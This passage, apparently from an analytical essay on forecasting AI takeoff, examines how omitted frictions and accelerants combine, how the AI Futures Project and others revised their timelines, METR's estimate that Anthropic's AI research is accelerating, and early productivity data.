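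Omitted frictions and accelerants cancel when the logarithms of their multipliers add up to zero. For example, in natural logarithms, ten frictions of ×0.9 contribute 10 × (−0.105) = −1.05, and three accelerants of ×1.4 contribute 3 × 0.336 = 1.01. The sum is −0.04, so real progress runs at 0.96 times the modelled speed.

One accelerant of ×1.4 offsets about three frictions of ×0.9. The number of items on each list means little, because a forecaster could equally describe three frictions of ×0.9 as one friction of ×0.73. The result depends heavily on the size of each factor. If each of the ten frictions were ×0.85 instead of ×0.9, progress would run at 0.54 times the modelled speed. With the original frictions and a fourth accelerant, it would run at 1.34 times the modelled speed.

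This calculation assumes that all the factors act on the same output over the same period. Suppose a model predicts a takeoff of four years. If a friction halves the speed throughout and an accelerant doubles it throughout, takeoff still lasts four years. But if the friction affects only the first half of the progress and the accelerant only the second half, the first half takes four years instead of two and the second half takes one instead of two. Takeoff then lasts five years, although the two factors still multiply to one.

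### Why cancelling does not make a forecast precise

Omissions that cancel in a forecaster's best guess can still leave a large error. Suppose the forecaster is unsure about each of the thirteen factors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in natural logarithms, or about 22% either way. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the total is

0.2 × √13 = 0.72

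This corresponds to a factor of 2.1 either way, and the true speed would fall within that range about two thirds of the time. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation becomes

0.2 × √(13 × (1 + 12 × 0.5)) = 1.91

which is a factor of 6.7. The table applies these ranges to a modelled takeoff of five years, the length in Davidson's medium case.

| How the errors are related | Factor either way | Range for the length of takeoff |
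|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.1 | 2.5 to 11 years |
| All correlated at 0.5 | 6.7 | 9 months to 35 years |
| Correlated at 0.5 within each list and −0.5 between the lists | 3.0 | 1.7 to 16 years |

Errors are correlated when they have a common cause. A forecaster who overrates AI's general ability will probably underestimate frictions and overestimate accelerants, and both mistakes make the forecast too fast. The last row describes the opposite situation, in which stronger accelerants bring stronger frictions. Leicht argues, for example, that faster progress provokes more public backlash.

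Simulations that draw each input independently leave out this kind of shared error. Kwa draws inputs this way in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs to eight. He finds that AI would take until after 2036 to automate 99% of AI research only if automation spreads slowly *and* ideas quickly become harder to find. If each condition had a 10% chance, both would hold 1% of the time if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they always occurred together. The AI Futures Model includes some correlations, for example between how fast AI improves at coding and at choosing research directions.

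Feedback makes precision even harder. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen. For instance, a 10% error in the returns to research can matter far more than a 10% error in the current speed of progress.

Whether the omissions cancel "on average" also depends on what the forecaster averages. In the example with independent errors, the median speed is 0.96 times the modelled speed. If the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, the mean speed is 1.24 times the modelled speed, which suggests that the model is too slow, but the mean length of takeoff is 1.36 times the modelled length, which suggests that it is too fast. Both ratios are above one because a few extreme cases pull the means up. Medians avoid this contradiction, so they are a better basis for any claim that omissions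 cancel.

### When no accelerant can make up for a friction

Cancellation can fail completely if a friction and an accelerant affect different tasks. Suppose output depends on two equally important tasks, X₁ and X₂, and nobody can move workers or equipment between them. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the CES function is

Y = 1 / (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

Both tasks start with a productivity of one, so output is one. If a friction halves the first task's productivity, output becomes 1/(1 + 0.5/X₂), where X₂ is the second task's productivity. Doubling X₂ then brings output to only 80% of its original level, and a hundredfold increase brings it to 99.5%. No finite increase in X₂ fully restores output.

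When σ is one, output is the square root of X₁ × X₂, so doubling the second task exactly offsets halving the first.

| σ | Output after one task halves | Speed-up of the other task that restores output | Output if the other task becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None is enough | 50% |
| 0.3 | 62% | None is enough | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | None is enough | Approaches 100% |
| 2/3 | 69% | 2.9-fold | 200% |
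| 1 | 71% | 2-fold | No limit |

Small losses are much easier to offset. When σ is 0.5, a 10% loss on one task can be offset by a 12.5% gain on the other. A 30% loss requires a 75% gain, a 40% loss requires the other task to run three times as fast, and a 49% loss requires it to run more than 25 times as fast. Adding logarithms is therefore a reasonable approximation for many small frictions spread across tasks, but it is inaccurate when one essential task becomes very slow.

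Moving workers between tasks also helps. If σ is 0.5 and people can move from the faster task to the slower one, making the faster task 2.9 times as fast restores the original output. Accelerants are therefore more likely to offset frictions when people have time to retrain and companies have time to reorganise.

AI forecasters must choose a formula for combining research labour with computing power. The AI Futures Model treats the two as slight complements, with a substitution parameter ρ of about −0.15, so unlimited computing power alone does not produce unlimited progress. Kwa multiplies the two, which removes that limit. He argues that the choice hardly matters because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold during the period he forecasts.

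A simple case that weights labour and compute equally partly supports him. If compute grows tenfold while labour stays fixed, research output rises 3.2-fold when the two multiply and 2.9-fold when they are slight complements. If compute grows a hundredfold, the figures are 10 and 6.8. With unlimited compute, output rises without limit when the two multiply, but only about a hundredfold when they are slight complements. The formulas differ most in the fastest takeoffs, where the gap between labour and compute grows widest.

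### Whether modellers mostly leave out frictions

One reason to expect omitted frictions to outweigh omitted accelerants is that modellers may leave out whatever is hard to measure. Real work, with its unclear goals and missing information, is harder to measure than benchmark performance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that benchmarks suggest AI can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

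A gap of that size could delay takeoff without slowing it. If task length doubles every four months, a constant 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, which would delay each milestone by about 20 months but leave the time between milestones unchanged. Naam argues that the gap is growing, however, and a growing gap would also make progress on real work slower than benchmarks suggest.

Accelerants can be just as hard to measure. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, and found it unclear how the model handles the most important questions about takeoff. One was how returns to software research fall as software approaches its limits, which is a friction. Another was how AI becomes better at research as companies train it with more compute, which is an accelerant. Both are missing because they are hard to measure, but that doesn't show which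 is larger.

A second reason to expect frictions to dominate is that projects tend to run late. Planners usually list the steps they know about and underestimate how often something unexpected will interrupt them. This is a good objection to forecasts that add up guesses about future steps, but a weaker one to forecasts that extend a trend, because the trend already includes the delays of past projects.

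The AI Futures Project's revisions support the expectation of delay. With median inputs, its early 2025 model predicted that an AI able to outperform a company's best coders would arrive in January 2027. The rebuilt model of December 2025 moved this milestone to December 2031. The forecasters attributed the difference of about five years to four changes.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
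| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about how fast AI can take on longer tasks | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | About 1 year |

All four changes moved the forecast later. Two of them partly corrected for frictions that the old model had omitted. It had left out the computing power that experiments need, and it had not properly allowed for software improvements becoming harder to find.

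But this is one model, and its early forecast may have led readers to look mainly for mistakes that made its takeoff too fast. The rebuilt model still omitted two important accelerants, AI's help with chip research and with the wider economy. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also finds that most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred over the following year and a half, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that unknown factors slow progress.

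Unknown factors have more room to delay a milestone than to bring it forward. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 10% chance that AI would automate coding by mid 2027, a 50% chance by mid 2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. These dates were about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years away. The late side is longer even in ratios, because the median is about four times as far away as the early date, while the late date is about nine times as far away as the median. A long tail like this makes the average date much later but need not change the median.

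### The multiple-stage fallacy

Long lists of obstacles can also make success look less likely than it is. This is the multiple-stage fallacy, which Yudkowsky illustrated with Donald Trump's nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his main complaint, that when people estimate the probability of each stage, they fail to assume that all the earlier ones succeeded.

Suppose takeoff requires AI companies to overcome ten obstacles, and each has an 80% chance of being manageable. If the obstacles are independent, the chance that all ten are manageable is 11%. If one underlying fact decides all of them, such as whether AI becomes good at organising research, the chance is 80%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer in both cases if the forecaster estimates each one assuming that the earlier obstacles were manageable, which raises the later probabilities in the second case.

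Raising the probability of each stage enough can feel reckless. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on an online reference site, warns that the fallacy is especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. To get a similar figure from two stages, a forecaster might have needed to give him an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then being nominated at the convention. Many careful forecasters would hesitate to go as high as 90%. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage will always put the total for ten stages below 11%, even if the correct figure is 97% for each stage and 74% overall.

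The same reluctance to use extreme probabilities can lead forecasters to overstate accelerants. Suppose a forecaster lists ten independent breakthroughs, any one of which would speed up takeoff, and gives each a 10% chance because a lower figure seems dismissive. The chance of at least one is then 65%. If the right figure for each is 2%, the chance of at least one is only 18%. A long list of either frictions or accelerants therefore needs careful probabilities.

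People also respond to obstacles, which a list of frictions can leave out. If companies halve the loss from each of the ten frictions, each factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and their product rises from 0.35 to 0.60. With the same three accelerants, progress would then run at 1.64 times the modelled speed instead of 0.96 times.

AI companies have responded to frictions by switching methods before. They first improved their models by training them on more text, then added training on human feedback, practice on long tasks and more computing time for each answer. METR's article suggests that one or two more such methods could keep progress going. However, any trend fitted to those years already includes the benefit of switching methods, even if the model doesn't represent it separately. Future switches therefore count as an extra accelerant only if they work better than past ones or deal with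 a new friction.

### How Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted their model

In December 2025, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, published adjustments for what their model omits. Both moved the start of takeoff later and made takeoff itself faster. Their first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. Their last is superintelligence, which they define as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

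| Forecast | Model's output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's median date for an automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid 2032 |
| Lifland's chance of superintelligence within one year of it | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland's chance of superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can do all AI research | 2030 | 2031 |

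Lifland's later date implies that progress towards an automated coder would run at about three quarters of the modelled speed. His main reason for choosing a later date was that the model probably contained unknown mistakes. He had made a similar adjustment to the earlier model, moving its date for superhuman coding from late 2028 to 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He also expected shortages of training data to cause some delay, whereas the model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms.

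For takeoff, he thought unknown mistakes would again tend to cause delay, but known accelerants were stronger. AI could help design chips, build them and expand the economy that pays for them. These effects take longer than software research, but he thought a year might be enough for them to matter. AI companies with abundant AI labour could also move to research that needs less computing power. These accelerants do little until AI can do most of the work, so they should affect the length of takeoff more than its starting date.

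Kokotajlo moved his dates back by a year, mainly out of caution. He thought the recent acceleration in AI progress was probably temporary, because companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning at the same rate. Private information moved him slightly toward earlier dates. He also widened his forecast in both directions, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AI would still not match people at almost everything by 2050. He judged by eye how much probability to move from slow takeoff scenarios to fast ones.

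Neither forecaster claimed that the omissions cancelled. In January 2026, Lifland's median date was about 1.5 years later than the model's for an automated coder, but about 1.5 years earlier for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His adjustments would therefore roughly cancel for some milestone in between, but not for the two he was forecasting. Davidson, however, judged that the omissions from his own model roughly cancelled at the median length of takeoff.

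The difference between two milestones' median dates can differ from the median gap between them, so it would be wrong to conclude that Lifland had shortened the typical gap between those milestones by three years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, he explains that his median dates for the two milestones are three years apart, but his median gap between them is about 1.25 years. For example, suppose an automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and AI that beats top experts follows one, three or one years later respectively. The median dates are 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but the median gap is one year.

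In the same interview, Lifland gave a median estimate of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence, with a one in five chance that it would take more than about ten years. So he still thought a slow takeoff was quite possible, even after adjusting for accelerants.

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, adjusted the forecast for one accelerant, faster chip production, and one friction, unknown steps that companies must do one after another. For the accelerant, he capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. For the friction, he set a minimum takeoff length of six months in about a quarter of the simulations, chosen at random. The caps shorten many very long takeoffs and the minimum lengthens some very short ones, so together they narrow the forecast, whereas multiplying every takeoff's length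 by two uncertain factors would have widened it.

By November 2026, new evidence suggested that the group's delays before automated research were too long. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. This had less than a 4% chance under even the fastest of the group's distributions, which used Kokotajlo's inputs.

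That evidence is much less informative about the accelerants they expected during takeoff. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research. The next step, from AI that can do all AI research to AI that beats top experts in every field, may depend on outside factors such as collecting data in those fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not studied it enough to take a firm position.

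If he is right, a friction would arrive at the stage where Lifland expects accelerants to dominate. More chips and faster AI research would offset this friction only if they helped AI gather the missing data or learn from much less of it. Otherwise they would speed up one essential task while another stayed slow.

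## What forecasts and measured AI progress show so far

Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, so events so far can test only the early part of each model, which covers how fast computing power, software and AI's abilities grow and how much AI already helps with research. Forecasts of these have had large errors in both directions. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model was too slow, the AI Futures Project's first model was too fast, and its replacement now looks too slow.

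### The Full Takeoff Model was too slow

With the inputs Davidson chose in 2023, the Full Takeoff Model predicted that AI would first be able to do all cognitive tasks in about 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer figures the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*, Epoch AI's later model, gives 2034 with its median inputs.

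Davidson was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how many operations each dollar would buy, though he overlooked that companies would also train their models for longer. His larger error was on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% he forecast. Over a decade, software becomes about 14 times as efficient at 30% a year and about 59,000 times as efficient at 200%. The difference is 3.6 orders of magnitude, nearly as large as the four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% automation in Davidson's central case.

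The same error makes the predicted takeoff both too late and too long. Raising annual software growth from 30% to 200% adds 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. In Davidson's example, which leaves out AI's help, this cuts the time to cross the gap from 8 years to 4.6.

The model already included this factor but gave it the wrong value, so the error is little evidence about omitted frictions or accelerants. It does show a weakness of relying on fitted rates to account for omitted factors. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, whose method Davidson built on, took its rate of algorithmic progress mainly from research on one image-recognition task. That rate reflects the setbacks and breakthroughs in image recognition, but language models progressed much faster.

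### Why the AI 2027 model moved by five years

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from doing all of a company's coding to superintelligence within a year. In the rebuilt model of December 2025, the four changes described earlier moved the forecast date of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031.

Only one of the delays, the one year added for the computing power that experiments need, came purely from a missing friction. The two-year delay, added because AI was expected to speed up research less before it can do all the coding, came partly from a missing friction and partly from mistakes. The forecasters had unknowingly assumed that software does not become harder to improve, so if AI permanently doubled the pace of research in the old model, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. They had also overestimated how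 much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. A programming error caused about half of that overestimate, and an optimistic choice of curve caused the rest.

The remaining two years came from new estimates of things the old model already included, such as growth in computing power and staff. About 0.6 of those years came from measurements showing that the length of tasks AI could complete 80% of the time had grown more slowly than predicted. Missing frictions therefore explain between one and three of the five years.

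The four changes to the forecast may multiply rather than add, even though the forecasters reported the delays as a sum. Counting from April 2025, the forecast wait for a superhuman coder rose from 21 months to 80. Four changes that each made the wait 40% longer would have about the same effect, since 1.4⁴ is about 3.8. The first change applied would then appear to add 8 months and the last 23, although all four were equally strong.

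The rebuild also added an accelerant by letting computing power keep growing after a superhuman coder exists, where the old model held it fixed. Takeoff still became slower at the median, because the forecasters now expected AI's research taste to improve more slowly. Each doubling of AI's effect on research took roughly 30% less time than the one before in the old model, but takes 20% longer in the new one when better taste is the only source of progress.

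The five-year revision is weak evidence about the real pace of AI, because the forecasters said changes to the model had moved their views more than new data had.

### AI 2027's predictions ran ahead of events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. It gives each prediction a pace, which is the speed of actual progress relative to the scenario, so 50% means that progress was half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 65%, but it varied widely between predictions.

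| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid 2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Progress on coding time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. AI's effect on software research was far behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

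The average also depends on the calculation method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their overall figure to about 75%, and by August 2026 the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. That last rise may be partly because the group stopped counting some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

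If progress continued at 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, the scenario's one-year takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid 2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted that period to mid 2028 to mid 2030. On this evidence, AI 2027's forecast was too fast, but by much less than the five-year revision suggests.

Todd found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI 2027 was one of the fastest forecasts of its time, so progress could be slower than it predicted and still faster than most people expected.

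Some forecasts were out of date within weeks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people 24 hours. The best model at the time could do this for tasks of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, METR's estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already considered her forecast much too conservative.

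The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduced a simpler method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the gain, which is uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

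The result depends heavily on the starting figure for coding uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months.

The group found it encouraging that this method, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates for an automated coder. But they chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

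### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated how much this speeds up research. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output rises by

U = M^β

where U is researcher uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is 2.8. The rest of a researcher's work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, limits the gain.

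Kwa then let the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work vary. If g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, and researchers divide their time in the best way, then

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Setting M to 8 gives the values in the table.

| σ | Speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
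| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Researcher uplift barely changes with σ because two effects offset each other. When σ is low, extra code adds little, so researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them much more time for everything else. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

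The figures also help narrow down σ. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most double. Kwa doubts that coding became more than 23 times as fast or that researchers now spend less than 17% of their time on it, so he puts σ at 0.5 or higher. This weakens the case for the most severe weak-link models of AI research, but with a σ of 0.5, even infinitely fast coding would make researchers only four times as productive.

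All of this assumes that new code is as useful as old code. Kwa estimates an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same functionality, a rough figure from a METR experiment, the range falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code they don't need because it has become easy or fun. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, thinks these problems could undermine the argument. If AI code were 1.5 times as long and half of it had almost no value, useful code would have risen only 2.7-fold and researcher uplift would be about 1.6.

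Research also needs experiments, so its pace rises less than researcher uplift. Kwa estimates the pace with a rule from Greenblatt that raises researcher uplift to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.6 makes it about 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Kwa's calculation includes only AI's help with coding. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times as productive, researcher uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

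### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured progress directly instead of inferring it from the amount of code. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free.

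METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

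METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. At 1.1, the bottom of the range, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That reading is much harder to defend once the internal models are included. The difference matters for takeoff because a single jump brings later milestones forward by a fixed amount, while a faster rate keeps widening the gap with earlier forecasts.

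The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR guessed that AI's share was 80%. Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was responsible.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the assessment most relevant to whether frictions will grow.

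Anthropic's public August report had been more cautious, putting the speed-up below two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

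### What a doubling implies

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must speed up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much more. Progress depends on both software and training compute, so if AI speeds up only software, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally, the researcher speedup has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Because easy improvements run out sooner when research is faster, she thinks the current speedup may be about 10 times.

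Kwa's figures for the spring imply a smaller acceleration. Under Cotra's assumptions, making software research 1.8 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. METR's higher estimate and Kwa's could both be right only if AI became much more helpful between spring and October or already helped with much more than coding.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to her estimate. But people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff are, so the staff's estimate may be less wrong.

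Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's figures, a result they had given less than a 4% chance in August. On a logarithmic scale, this is about 80% of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. By their estimate, AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although most of the scenario's other predictions have run late.

A surprise that large can mean the model was too slow or the measurement is too high. Suppose METR's method would give such a reading 80% of the time if AI's effect were that large, and 10% of the time if it were not. A forecaster who had put the chance of an effect that large at 4% should then raise it only to 25%. The group became more confident than that partly because it had other evidence and doubts about its own model. If METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 is right and AI's share is still 80%, progress is about 1.3 times as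 fast as it would be without AI. That would be at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when AI will be able to do all AI research.

| Method | Median or central date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported researcher uplift | Mid 2028 |
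| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend AI's growing effect on research per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps simulations that were very unlikely under the original model, so its result would be misleading if METR's estimate were wrong. The date is later if the group also requires that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because a higher starting point in May implies slower growth since then. Most of the other methods extend data from Anthropic, so they are not independent checks on METR's assessment.

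The forecasters considered wrong inputs and missing mechanisms as explanations for their error but reached no firm conclusion. One of their main candidates is that they underestimated AI's effect on research when it is close to automating all coding. The largest correction to their model in December 2025 had reduced AI's effect on research before full coding automation. Adding diminishing returns may still have been right, but the other part of the correction may have gone too far.

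Research taste may also have improved sooner than the takeoff model assumed. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which a Claude model matched human experts at choosing research directions on tasks with checkable answers.

### Doubts about the faster pace

The gap between benchmarks and real work is one reason to doubt the faster pace. Naam calculates from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people 26.7 hours. Data from inside OpenAI suggest that the task length is actually about 12 minutes, and Google's data suggest about 9. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's data predict.

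If real work improves that slowly, tasks with unclear goals could limit the pace of AI research, and the acceleration METR measured would fade. But Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, which may be ahead of both. Anthropic has published nothing comparable, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its models have the same weakness.

Mowshowitz accepts that progress has sped up but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI will be able to do all AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues consider it likely. He also thinks many forecasters were surprised only because they had discounted what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress.

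The forecasts and measurements are not fully independent. Lifland and Kokotajlo worked on AI 2027 and on the model that replaced it, and they graded their own predictions. METR, where Kwa and Cotra work, produced the time horizons used in that model and the assessment that later contradicted it. Kwa, Cotra and Kokotajlo all drew on Greenblatt's judgements. A mistake shared by this small group could affect most of the evidence.

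Correcting each forecast for the previous one's error would also have failed. Moving AI 2027's dates earlier because the Full Takeoff Model had been too slow would have made them less accurate. Moving the December 2025 dates later because AI 2027 had been too fast would have put them further from the group's own view eleven months afterwards.

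## What productivity and growth figures show so far

Anthropic's AI models have improved roughly twice as fast since late 2025, but the American economy shows no comparable change. Growth models with weak links predict such a gap, because tasks that AI can't yet do limit total output. The gap alone doesn't confirm those models, since the economy would look much the same if firms used little AI.

### The latest figures

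Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average annual growth for the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. The bureau raised its estimate of that average from 2.0% to 2.2% in early 2026.

Productivity figures for single quarters are too noisy to show much. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a preliminary annual rate of 3.6%, but Quartz (2026) reports that the first-quarter rate was revised from 0.8% to 0.3%. The business cycle also distorts the figures. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a measure that adjusts for how hard people and machines are being worked. It rose by just 0.2% over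 the year to the end of 2025.

Total output grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. Axios attributed the government's upward revision to consumer spending and business investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. If one costs $10 billion and contains $6 billion of imported chips, building it adds $4 billion. According to an article published by the IMF (2026), GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution for this reason, and understate its wider effects because they miss productivity gains elsewhere.

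In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve researchers Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The researchers still think large and lasting productivity gains are likely.

Studies of specific uses or industries find more evidence of productivity gains than economy-wide studies do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship across the economy. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* shows faster productivity growth and slower hiring in American industries more exposed to AI. This is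 only a correlation, and those industries may differ in other ways.

### How much AI should have added by now

AI is still doing too little work to have much effect on national figures. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of the work people do, and that people used it for about a tenth of that. They assume that it makes this work 35–57% more productive, or 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms. Their results for small amounts of AI use roughly follow this rule:

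rise in productivity = labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain per task

With labour's share at 0.6, the rise is 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45), or about 0.3–0.4% in total. Over two years, that is at most 0.2 percentage points a year, no more than the revision to average growth since 2019.

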